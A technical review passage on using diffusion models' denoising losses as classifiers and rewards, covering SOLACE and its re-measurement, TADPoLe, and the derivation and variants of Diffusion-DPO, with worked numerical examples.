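These results are far better than an uninformative loss could produce, but later work found that performance varies between tasks. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The classifiers were good at spatial position, roughly level with CLIP models on complex attributes, and worse at recognising and counting objects. Models that generate better images did not score higher. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium averaged 39%, while its predecessors averaged 43%, and Krojer and colleagues had seen a similar drop with the newer Stable Diffusion XL.

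The drop comes partly from testing models on images they didn't generate. This is encouraging for rewards, because in reward training a model normally scores its own images. Jeong and colleagues generated images from GenEval's prompts with each model and had three people pick out the correct ones. The models classified their own correct images well but did much worse on each other's, with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium losing up to 38 points on images of two objects. Reweighting the noise levels with a small labelled sample also helped, raising Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 63% to 98% on one test of matching attributes to objects. The models matched images to their original prompts less often when the set included failed generations, so the loss does reflect some of a model's own mistakes.

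But accuracy on a task correlated with the model's ability to generate that kind of image (0.77). So the score is probably least reliable on the prompts a model handles worst, where a reward would be most useful.

The loss is also less reliable for small objects. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Stable Diffusion 2 could pick the correct caption over one that got one object wrong, using scenes with one large object and several smaller ones. Accuracy was 95.3% when the error concerned the large object and the correct caption named that object first. It fell to 58.5% when the error concerned a small object and the correct caption named the large one last. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.8% between the same conditions. A separate analysis traced the effect to object size rather than word order. The loss adds up squared errors over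 the whole image, and a prompt slightly changes the prediction everywhere, so small changes across a large area can outweigh a big change in a small area.

Backgrounds interfere for the same reason. The subtraction removes a background's difficulty only to the extent that the prompt leaves the prediction there unchanged. When Fathi and colleagues used photographs with altered background textures, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4%, while OpenCLIP's fell from 97.5% to 90.1%. However, the diffusion classifier was less likely to give one object's colour to another. With a fruit in its natural colour next to a second fruit, it chose the second fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP, though it was still right in only 21% of cases.

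The evidence favours using the drop in loss caused by the prompt as a reward, rather than the loss itself, but only for judging how well an image matches its prompt. The evidence is strongest for the main objects in a scene and their positions, and weak for counts and small details such as a misspelled letter. Neither score has been shown to measure realism or visual appeal. A reward for those qualities needs information from outside the model, such as people's choices between pairs of images, though a reward learned from such choices also makes errors.

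## Can a model be trained with a denoising loss as its only reward?

A diffusion model can improve when its only reward is the drop in loss that the prompt causes, although the evidence so far comes from one image model. Researchers disagree about whether it can improve when the reward is simply a low loss. Kim and Cho reported gains from such a reward with SOLACE. Lee and colleagues found almost no gains in the released SOLACE model, and when they trained a model themselves on the same kind of reward, its images got much worse.

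### How SOLACE computes its reward

Kim and Cho fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the Flow-GRPO algorithm, replacing the external reward with one computed from the model itself. For each prompt, the model generates 16 images from different starting noise, using guidance. The training code keeps each image as a latent x₀ and never decodes it into pixels. It draws four noise samples and includes the negative of each, giving eight that average exactly zero. Every image in the group gets the same eight samples, so no image is scored on easier noise by chance.

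The network then predicts the velocity v for each noised latent, given the prompt but without guidance. Kim and Cho convert this to a noise estimate by adding the known clean latent, ε̂ = v + x₀. The error in the estimate is therefore

ε̂ − ε = v − (ε − x₀)

This is exactly the error in the velocity, so SOLACE's "noise recovery" error is the ordinary flow-matching loss. Without x₀, the noise estimate would be xₜ + (1 − t)·v, and its squared error would be (1 − t)² times as large. The difference has practically no effect on the reward, because the next step takes a logarithm, which turns the factor into an added constant that is the same for all images at that noise level.

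The score at one noise level is

−log(MSE + 0.000001)

where MSE is the squared error averaged over the eight draws, and the small number prevents a logarithm of zero. An error that is 10% lower earns about 0.105 more, whether the errors are large or small. The code calculates this score at five noise levels from the later, cleaner part of the sampler's schedule. It standardises the scores at each level across the batch, so that each level has equal influence, and averages them. The result is no longer a bound on log-probability, because the ELBO adds up the errors themselves and not their logarithms.

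GRPO turns the averages into advantages and makes the sampling steps behind above-average images more probable. This changes which images the model produces, but doesn't directly lower the loss on any image. Training includes a KL penalty with β = 0.04. Running 2,000 iterations takes about 30 hours on eight GPUs. No person or outside model scores the images, but the method still needs prompts. Kim and Cho use the ones that Liu and colleagues wrote for training text rendering.

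### Reported gains and a second measurement

The table compares Kim and Cho's results with those that Lee and colleagues obtained from the public SOLACE model. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the last three rows give scores from models of human preference.

| Measure | Original: before | Original: after | Re-measured: before | Re-measured: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
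| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.687 | 0.692 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.41 | 22.37 | 22.36 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.276 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

In the original figures, SOLACE nearly matches Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model three times the size, on GenEval and OCR. The preference scores barely change, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that their reward does not align strongly with human preference. In the second measurement, by Lee and colleagues, the GenEval and OCR gains disappear too. The two teams' GenEval scores differ more for the starting model than for SOLACE, while their OCR scores differ more for SOLACE. Lee and colleagues gave both models the same starting noise for each image, which makes their comparison less subject to chance.

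Kim and Cho also ran a user study with about 3,600 responses from 40 people. Participants preferred SOLACE's images to the base model's for their realism and appeal, and for how well they matched the text. If participants judged the released model, they responded to something the automatic scores don't capture.

Lee and colleagues then trained their own model on the low-loss reward. It did worse than the base model on every measure, with its GenEval score falling to 0.474 and its OCR accuracy to 0.446. Its images were also simpler. On the OCR prompts, the average PNG file shrank from 377 to 203 KiB. Their settings closely matched SOLACE's published ones, except that they drew separate noise for each image. Drawing separate noise should only make the ranking noisier, so it is unlikely to explain a consistent shift toward simple pictures.

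Results on other models are inconclusive. Kim and Cho report that GenEval rose from 0.51 to 0.58 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but the published score for that model without SOLACE is 0.71. With FLUX.1-Dev, another flow-matching model, GenEval stayed at 0.66 while OCR rose from 0.61 to 0.65. With the older SDXL, GenEval rose from 0.23 to 0.25, although the same paper lists SDXL at 0.55 elsewhere. With Wan2.1, a small video model, subject and background consistency each rose by 0.01.

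### Why the ranking fails within a group

Kim and Cho support their reward by comparing sampling settings. For an example prompt, the average score rose from 0.31 for images made in 10 steps without guidance to 0.52 with guidance, and to 0.98 with guidance and 20 steps. The images also looked better at each stage. But GRPO ranks 16 images made with the same settings for the same prompt, and a score that distinguishes good settings from bad ones may not identify the better images within such a group.

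Lee and colleagues tested the score under those conditions by checking whether, in pairs of images for the same prompt, the more correct image had the lower loss. It did in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on OCR, which is about chance. The score's correlation with file size was about −0.75, as expected given that simple images tend to have lower loss.

They also calculated the score with an empty prompt. Within a group, the scores with and without the prompt had a correlation of 0.999. The average errors they report for the base model imply that the prompt lowers the error by only about 2%, so differences in how hard the images are to denoise affect the score far more than the prompt does.

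### Which design choices matter

Kim and Cho varied the method one part at a time. All the figures below are their own.

| Version | GenEval | OCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Frozen copy computes the score | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Guidance used in the score | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 4 noise draws | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 16 noise draws | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 8 images per prompt | 0.70 | 0.64 |
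| 32 images per prompt | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Separate reward for each sampling step | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Negative advantages set to zero | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Trained on GenEval prompts | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trained on PickScore prompts | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The gain in OCR disappears when a frozen copy of the starting model computes the score instead of the live model, and most of it disappears when the training prompts don't ask for text. Kim and Cho suggest that the live model's score becomes more reliable as the model improves. They explain the harm from guidance by noting that a guided score measures a mixture of two predictions, so the model might improve its score without improving the prediction that uses the prompt.

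Groups of 32 made the model worse than it was before training. The batch size was fixed, so larger groups left fewer different prompts in each batch, and Kim and Cho think this encouraged over-optimisation. The effect of the number of draws is uncertain. Kim and Cho's project page for an earlier version gives GenEval scores of 0.66 for 4 draws and 0.67 for 16, while the paper gives 0.71 and 0.70. Differences of a few hundredths in this table are therefore weak evidence.

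### How training collapses to blank images

SOLACE found that the reward can destroy the model. When training used more than about 60% of the sampling steps, or the 16 images were generated without guidance, the average score rose sharply and the images became blank or textureless. The KL penalty alone did not prevent this.

Blank images are easy to denoise because the clean latent is easy to predict. The velocity error equals the error in the network's prediction of x₀, divided by t. If the network recognizes a flat grey image, its prediction is almost exact, and it can treat all the remaining variation in xₜ as noise. The logarithm strengthens the incentive to produce blank images, since halving an error of 0.02 raises the score by as much as halving an error of 0.4.

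A simplified version of the objective shows why the KL penalty may not help. Suppose there are finitely many possible outputs and the reward is exactly the live model's log-probability, log π. The objective is then

E[log π] − β·E[log π − log π_ref] = (1 − β)·E[log π] + β·E[log π_ref]

The average of log π is highest when the model always produces the same output, so if β is less than 1, the optimal model produces only the output that is most probable under the reference model. When a frozen model supplies the reward, log π_ref replaces log π, and the optimum is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This distribution is more concentrated than the reference model's but still includes every output the reference model could produce. SOLACE's standardised score is not a log-probability, so its β of 0.04 can't be inserted into these formulas. However, the formulas are consistent with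 Kim and Cho's observation that a frozen scorer did not cause severe over-optimisation.

To prevent collapse, SOLACE trains the model only on later sampling steps. Training uses 10 steps and updates the model on steps four through nine. Kim and Cho describe the early steps as easy to exploit, probably because an image's overall layout forms in the early, high-noise steps. A model that can change only the later steps has less freedom to turn a scene into a flat field.

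With these settings, Kim and Cho found no loss of variety. They generated 64 images for each of 50 prompts, and the average distance between images in CLIP's feature space was 0.952 before training and 0.955 after. Scores on a benchmark of rare combinations of concepts barely changed. But the collapse that Lee and colleagues observed happened with the same six-step window and guidance during generation, so these precautions don't always work.

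### Training on PickScore first

Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to models that Flow-GRPO had already trained on an outside reward. For the model trained on PickScore, they report that SOLACE raised GenEval from 0.54 to 0.77 and lowered PickScore from 23.50 to 22.73. They see this as evidence that SOLACE undoes reward hacking, because a model trained to get high PickScores recovered its ability to follow prompts.

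Lee and colleagues measured the public versions of both models and found no recovery. GenEval went from 0.75 to 0.72, OCR accuracy from 0.73 to 0.68, and PickScore from 23.47 to 22.70. Both teams found that the model lost about two thirds of the PickScore gain from its earlier training. They disagree about whether the PickScore-trained model's GenEval score was low to begin with. Kim and Cho's project page gives a third GenEval score for that model, 0.67, which may be a copying error, since their paper gives the same number for the model trained on OCR.

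Kim and Cho report that the model trained on GenEval fell slightly on GenEval, from 0.95 to 0.92, and the model trained on OCR fell slightly on OCR, from 0.92 to 0.89, while each improved on the other measure. The second measurement again found no such improvement. OCR accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.68 in the GenEval-trained model, and GenEval fell from 0.70 to 0.69 in the OCR-trained model.

### Rewarding only what the prompt contributes

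Lee and colleagues replace the low-loss reward with a logarithmic version of S, the loss without the prompt minus the loss with it:

D = log MSE(∅) − log MSE(c)

If a busy background doubles both errors, S doubles but D stays the same. In their test on pairs of images for the same prompt, D picked the more correct image 60% of the time on GenEval and 63% on OCR, and it had little correlation with file size. This signal is weak for any single pair, but training averages it over many thousands of images.

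With D as the only reward, OCR accuracy rose from 0.626 to 0.704, PickScore from 22.37 to 22.56 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. GenEval rose only from 0.687 to 0.706. When the PickScore-trained model was also trained on D, its PickScore rose from 23.47 to 23.55, but its GenEval score fell from 0.75 to 0.74.

Some of this could have come from imitating stronger guidance. If D were exactly log[p(x | c)/p(x)], with a frozen model supplying both probabilities, the optimum under a KL penalty would be proportional to

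p(x | c)^(1 + 1/β) / p(x)^(1/β)

which is the distribution that classifier-free guidance aims at with s = 1 + 1/β. Lee and colleagues therefore tried five guidance strengths on the base model. The best OCR accuracy was 0.644, well below 0.704, so guidance does not account for the gain in text rendering. The best GenEval score was 0.690, compared with 0.706 for the model trained on D, and Lee and colleagues call these two results comparable.

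A model could also raise D merely by getting worse at denoising without a prompt. On a fixed set of images, the trained model's error without a prompt was slightly lower than the base model's, so this did not happen. The evidence covers only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is its main weakness. Each score also requires twice as many network runs as SOLACE's.

### Using a frozen image model to train movement

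Both SOLACE and the earlier TADPoLe were inspired by score distillation, which DreamFusion used in 2022 to create 3D objects from text. DreamFusion adjusted an object until its rendered views matched the text, according to a frozen image model's denoising predictions.

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, applied the idea to simulated bodies with TADPoLe. After each action, a simulator renders a picture of the body. The training code adds noise ε to it, and a frozen Stable Diffusion 2.1 predicts that noise both with an instruction, such as "a person kneeling", and without one. The reward has two terms:

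align = ‖ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)‖²

rec = ‖ε̂(∅) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(c) − ε‖²

reward = symlog(2000·align) + symlog(200·rec)

Symlog shrinks large values but keeps their sign: symlog(x) = sign(x)·log(1 + |x|). The second term, rec, is the drop in loss caused by the text for one noise draw. The first term, align, gives a higher reward for a larger squared difference, the opposite of SOLACE, but it compares two predictions and does not use the true noise. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that text changes the prediction more when the picture already contains something the text describes.

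The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose that for one entry the prediction is 0.2 without the text and 0.6 with it, so align is 0.16. If the true noise is 0.8, the text improved the prediction and rec is 0.32. If the true noise is 0, the text made the prediction worse and rec is −0.32, but align is still 0.16. For an ideal model and pictures that come from the distribution the text describes, the two terms have the same average. A policy in training produces many pictures that don't come from that distribution, and for these align can reward a large change in the prediction even when the change makes it less accurate.

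With a denoising loss as its only reward, a simulated humanoid learned to stand almost as well as one trained on the simulator's own reward (a return of 254, compared with 288). It also learned to kneel, which humanoids trained on three competing text-based rewards did not. Recognizing walking requires several frames, so Luo and colleagues used a video model for that task. The humanoid's return was 146, compared with 26 for a reward based on a video–text matching model and 275 for the simulator's reward. A simulated dog reached only 60 out of a possible 280 or so.

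On ten robot-arm tasks, TADPoLe succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for a reward based on CLIP. The reward in these experiments also included a separate signal for completing the task, so the diffusion model was not its only source. Performance depended heavily on the scale of the reward. In a three-run test of humanoid walking, removing symlog without adjusting the weights cut the average return from 226 to 5.

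A successor, *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng et al., 2025), kept the video version of the reward but adapted the video model to the robot's surroundings. The best method froze the large model and combined its predictions with those of a small model trained on 25 demonstrations from each of seven tasks. Average success on nine tasks, seven of them new to the small model, rose from 39.8% to 68.3%. Directly fine-tuning the large model on the same demonstrations lowered it to 31.0%. Results for individual tasks varied widely, with only three runs each, but the averages suggest that a denoising reward works better when the scorer incorporates some information about the scenes it scores.

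Other recent work uses video models without relying on their denoising errors. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a video of the task, generated by the model, as a goal for the robot to match.

### What a model can learn from its own confidence

TADPoLe transfers knowledge from a large image model to a policy that starts with none. SOLACE uses the same network to make the images and score them, so it has no more knowledgeable model to learn from, but it can make a model more consistent. Suppose a model can produce only two images for a prompt, a correct one with probability 60% and a wrong one with probability 40%. If the reward is the frozen model's log-probability and β = 1, the optimal policy squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the correct image appears 69% of the time. If the model starts out correct only 40% of the time,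 the same training lowers that to 31%.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in language models that sample several answers to a question and reward the most common one. If 10 of 16 answers share a mistake and 4 are right, the 10 are rewarded and the 4 are not, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. In controlled experiments on arithmetic, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Errors also built up during training, because each update made the model more confident in the rewarded mistakes.

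They addressed this by pooling the answers of several different models, which improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model method and brought them within 3.6% of training with verified answers. Pooling may be harder to apply to images. Jeong and colleagues found that diffusion models recognise their own correct images much better than each other's, so a second image model's score could be more independent but less accurate.

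## How does a preference between two outputs become a difference of losses?

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) trains on people's choices between two images without first building a reward model. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for language models. The resulting loss contains only four squared errors, but some steps in its derivation are not exact. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

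### From a reward to a choice

The derivation starts from the implicit reward of the optimal policy π\*:

R(x, c) = β·log[π\*(x | c)/π_ref(x | c)] + β·log Z(c)

This formula is exact, but Z(c) sums over every possible output, so nobody can compute it.

The next step is an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards. Write x⁺ for the preferred output and x⁻ for the rejected one. Then

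P(x⁺ over x⁻) = σ(R(x⁺, c) − R(x⁻, c)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of one unit gives the output with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of two gives it 88%. The odds multiply across comparisons, so if people choose A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the model implies that they choose A over C nine times in ten. It can't describe a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

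Both outputs answer the same prompt, so inserting the formula for R makes Z(c) cancel:

P(x⁺ over x⁻) = σ(β·log[π\*(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)] − β·log[π\*(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)])

This is exact if the Bradley–Terry model holds. DPO then puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown π\* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this substitution as an approximation. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the fitted policy would match π\*, but a real dataset covers only a few of the possible outputs.

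### From probability ratios to denoising losses

A language model that writes one word at a time can compute these probabilities directly. Diffusion-DPO replaces each log-ratio with the improvement in denoising loss over the reference model,

I(x) = L_ref(x) − L_policy(x)

where L is the ELBO-weighted loss. This is an approximation, but an error that is the same for both outputs cancels in the subtraction. The margin is therefore exact if fine-tuning changes the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability by the same amount on x⁺ and x⁻.

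Wallace and colleagues reach this point by assigning the reward to the whole sampling path and penalising the KL divergence between the two models' paths. That divergence is at least as large as the one between their outputs, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one. The reward of an output then becomes an average over the paths the model could have taken to reach it. Nobody can sample those paths efficiently, so the derivation makes the same approximation as before and uses paths from the noising process instead. The rest of the derivation is exact. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each step's log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared distances, much as in the derivation of the ELBO.

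*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li et al., 2025) avoids the approximation by defining an output's reward as an average over noising paths. The derivation is cleaner but applies to a slightly different reward.

Kim and colleagues object that noised copies of finished images do not reflect the steps a model takes when it generates an image. They report better results when they replace the true noise in the loss with the predictions of two other models, one fine-tuned on preferred images and one on rejected images.

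One obstacle remains. I(x) is an average over noise levels and noise draws, and it sits inside log σ, so an accurate estimate would take many network runs for every update. The function −log σ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

−log σ(average margin) ≤ average of −log σ(margin)

Training minimises the right-hand side, which needs only one noise level per update. This bounding step is separate from the approximation of probabilities by losses, a distinction that *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also makes. Because of that approximation, the final loss isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the DPO loss with true probabilities.

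### The loss and its gradient

Let e(x) be the policy's squared error in predicting the noise in xₜ, and e_ref(x) the reference model's error on the same noised output. The margin at noise level t is

m = [e_ref(x⁺) − e(x⁺)] − [e_ref(x⁻) − e(x⁻)]

and the Diffusion-DPO loss is

−log σ(β·T·w(t)·m)

averaged over pairs, noise levels and noise draws. T is the number of noise levels in the original training and w(t) is the timestep weighting. A positive margin means that the policy has improved on the reference model by more for the preferred output.

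The signs are easy to misread, because papers write them differently. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of β and so reverses all four signs inside the brackets. Lee, Li and colleagues also reverse the four signs but show no minus sign, because they multiply by a negative factor, the rate at which log-SNR changes with t.

The gradient follows from the chain rule, as *Reg-DPO* (2025) sets out. Each update lowers the policy's loss on the preferred output and raises it on the rejected one, and multiplies both changes by

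β·T·w(t)·[1 − σ(β·T·w(t)·m)]

The factor in square brackets is the probability, under the current policy, of the choice the person did not make. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence. The reference model is frozen, so its two errors have no gradient and affect only this factor. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0, every factor is ½, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

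The loss depends only on the difference between how much the model improves at denoising the preferred output and how much it improves on the rejected one, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising the preferred output. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) attributes this problem to raising the denoising error on the rejected output too aggressively.

### A worked margin

In the Gaussian example, when signal and noise are equally strong, the expected loss on an output x₀ is 0.25 + 0.25·(x₀ − μ)². Suppose the reference mean is 0, training has moved the policy's mean to 0.5, and a person prefers the output 1 to the output −1.

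| Term | Sign in the margin | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model on the preferred output | + | 0.5000 |
| Policy on the preferred output | − | 0.3125 |
| Reference model on the rejected output | − | 0.5000 |
| Policy on the rejected output | + | 0.8125 |

The improvement is +0.1875 on the preferred output and −0.3125 on the rejected one, so the margin is 0.5. More of this margin comes from the model getting worse at denoising the rejected output than from it getting better at denoising the preferred one. Over all noise levels, with the ELBO's weighting, the improvements are 0.375 and −0.625. Their difference, 1.0, is exactly the difference between the two log-probability ratios.

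The implied choice probability depends on the scale, β·T·w(t). The next table also shows the size of the update, including the scale, for this pair and for one with the opposite margin.

| Scale | Implied probability of the person's choice | Update weight at m = 0.5 | Update weight at m = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.07 | 9.93 |

The example also shows how loose the Jensen bound can be. If both outputs receive the same noise draw, the noise cancels and the margin is always 0.5. If the draws are separate, the margin varies with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At scale 10, the loss at the average margin is then 0.007, but the average loss is about 0.20, so most of the loss that training reduces there comes from random noise. In a real network, shared noise would cancel only partly. Lee, Li and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with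 proposing shared noise but draw the noise separately themselves, which they consider better grounded in theory and found slightly better in practice.

### What β and the number of timesteps do

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates two effects of β in the loss. β multiplies the gradient, and it also determines how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes the same point about a related loss for language models. With a larger β, the updates from correctly ranked pairs shrink sooner, and those from wrongly ranked pairs get larger. In the table above, raising the scale from 1 to 10 reduces the update on the correctly ranked pair to less than a fifth of its size and makes the update on the wrongly ranked pair 16 times as large.

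The Adam optimiser, which is standard in this work, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so it largely removes an overall multiplier but not the change in how much each pair counts.

The factor T appears because the log-ratio for a path is a sum over T steps. Training samples one step at random and multiplies its term by T to estimate the whole sum. With the exact ELBO weights, the choice of T hardly matters, because doubling the number of steps roughly halves the contribution of each. In practice, developers often replace those weights with a constant. Doubling T then doubles the scale, just as doubling β would. Kim and colleagues leave T out of their final formula, so their β must include it.

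A value of β from one paper rarely carries over to another. Lee, Li and colleagues tried DPO with values from 2,000 to 4,000 for SDXL and from 100 to 300 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Large values can partly reflect whether the code averages or sums the squared errors. An SDXL latent for a 1,024-by-1,024 image has 65,536 entries, so a β of 3,000 applied to the average squared error has the same effect as a β of about 0.05 applied to the sum.

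### Ranked lists with reward values

Many datasets contain more than two images for a prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. With two images, it is identical to Bradley–Terry, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes. For three images with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. A loss built on Plackett–Luce can use the same denoising improvements as Diffusion-DPO, but a ranking still doesn't show how much better one image is than the next.

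Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, use the reward values themselves in a method called Diffusion LAIR. For a list of N images with rewards Rᵢ, they compute each image's share and subtract the average share:

wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/τ) − 1/N

The temperature τ controls how strongly the best image dominates. With sᵢ as the weighted improvement in loss on image i, the training loss is

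−Σ wᵢ·sᵢ + (κ/N)·Σ sᵢ²

The first term decreases when the model improves on images with above-average shares and gets worse on the rest. The second penalises large changes in either direction. The minimum gives each image a target of sᵢ = N·wᵢ/(2κ). For three images with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and κ = 1, the targets are +0.40, −0.05 and −0.35. Diffusion-DPO has no such target, because −log σ keeps falling as the margin grows.

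The targets are not always reachable, however. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang, Ermon and colleagues set κ to 0.00025 and used lists of up to 30 images. In a full list, an image with nearly the whole share has a target of about 58,000. But an improvement can't exceed the reference model's own loss, which is at most about 16,000 if the code sums errors over the latent's 16,384 entries with a weight of one. An image with almost no share has a target of −2,000, which is reachable. The penalty may therefore mainly limit how far training raises the loss on poor images. Changing its strength in either direction lowered PickScore, from 21.99 to 21.32 with a κ five times smaller and to 21.73 with one five times larger.

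The training data came from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has roughly one million entries but only about 59,000 different prompts. Wang, Ermon and colleagues grouped the images by prompt and scored them with PickScore, so their method learned from a reward model rather than directly from people's choices. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method raised the GenEval score from 42.4% to 51.4%, compared with 43.3% for Diffusion-DPO. With SDXL, the method raised it from 55.1% to 59.2%, compared with 57.2% for Diffusion-DPO, but lowered the score for counting objects from 42.8% to 39.7%.

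They also removed parts of the reward information. These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 test prompts.

| Information used | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the reward values | 21.99 | 0.81 |
| Only which image scored highest | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| Only the order, with equal spacing | 21.73 | 0.58 |

Most of the benefit thus comes from identifying the best image. Long lists add little. In a smaller test on 100 prompts, limiting every list to two images gave a PickScore of 21.89, compared with 21.95 for lists of up to 30. The advantage over Diffusion-DPO probably comes more from the PickScore labels and the squared penalty than from using lists instead of pairs.

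### Graded gaps between two images

A dataset of pairs can also record how much better one output is than the other. Lee, Li and colleagues generate 16 images per prompt and give each one a calibrated reward, which is its average probability of beating each of the other 15 according to a reward model. Their loss is the squared difference between the gap in calibrated rewards and β times the margin, so the margin has a finite target for each pair. With three reward models combined, this method raised the GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In a separate comparison on SDXL with PickScore as the reward, it reached a PickScore of 22.83, compared with 22.74 for DPO trained on generated images.

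Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, estimate the gap without a reward model. Preference datasets record which generator made each image, so their method, ArenaPO, can treat every comparison as a match between two generators. It estimates a mean quality and a spread for each generator, and models an image's quality as a random draw from its generator's distribution. The difference in quality between two images, D, is then normally distributed before the person chooses. Taking D as the chosen image's quality minus the other's, the choice implies that D is positive, and ArenaPO estimates the gap as the average of D given that D > 0.

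If the winning generator's mean is 4.80 higher than the loser's, the choice was no surprise and the estimated gap is also 4.80. If the two are nearly level, with a difference of 0.13, the gap is 0.94. If the winner comes from a generator whose mean is 3.62 lower, the gap is only 0.32. The loss becomes

−log σ(β·T·w(t)·(m − γ·gap))

with γ = 0.001 to match the units of the margin. Pairs with a large estimated gap keep a strong influence until the policy separates them by more. The estimate depends only on the two generators and the winner, so an easy choice and a close one between the same generators receive the same gap.

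Both 2026 methods did better than Diffusion-DPO on PartiPrompts when used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic data. The two teams measured different starting scores for the same model, so scores can only be compared safely within a row.

| Source and measure | Before training | Diffusion-DPO | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Ermon and colleagues, PickScore | 21.24 | 21.50 | 21.99 |
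| Wang, Ermon and colleagues, ImageReward | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues, PickScore | 21.44 | 21.67 | 21.98 |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues, ImageReward | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

The size of ArenaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO depends on the training data. On a different set of prompts, ArenaPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.69 after training on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 0.17 for Diffusion-DPO. After training on HPD v3, a newer dataset with images from more generators, ArenaPO scored 0.70 and Diffusion-DPO scored 0.58.

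Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the estimated gaps matter by giving every pair the same gap. On that set of prompts, after training on Pick-a-Pic, a uniform gap of 2 raised PickScore from Diffusion-DPO's 21.31 to 21.74 and ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.64. The estimated gaps raised them to 21.84 and 0.69. The uniform gap therefore accounts for 80% to 90% of the gain, although Li, Zhao and colleagues describe its improvements as limited. Varying the gap from pair to pair accounts for the rest.

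## Why can preference training raise the loss on preferred outputs?

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the margin, so a model can lower its training loss while getting worse at denoising the preferred output, as long as it worsens more on the rejected one.

### Both losses can rise together

In the Gaussian example, the expected loss at half noise is 0.25 + 0.25·(x₀ − μ)². Suppose the reference mean is 0 and a person prefers the output 1 to the output 0.5. The table shows the policy's mean as training increases it, with a scale of 1.

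| Policy mean | Loss on the preferred output | Loss on the rejected output | Margin | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

When the mean reaches 3, the loss on the preferred output has risen by 0.75 and the loss on the rejected output by 1.5, yet the training loss has fallen throughout. In this example the margin is always a quarter of the mean, so it has no maximum and keeps growing after the mean passes 1, where the loss on the preferred output is lowest.

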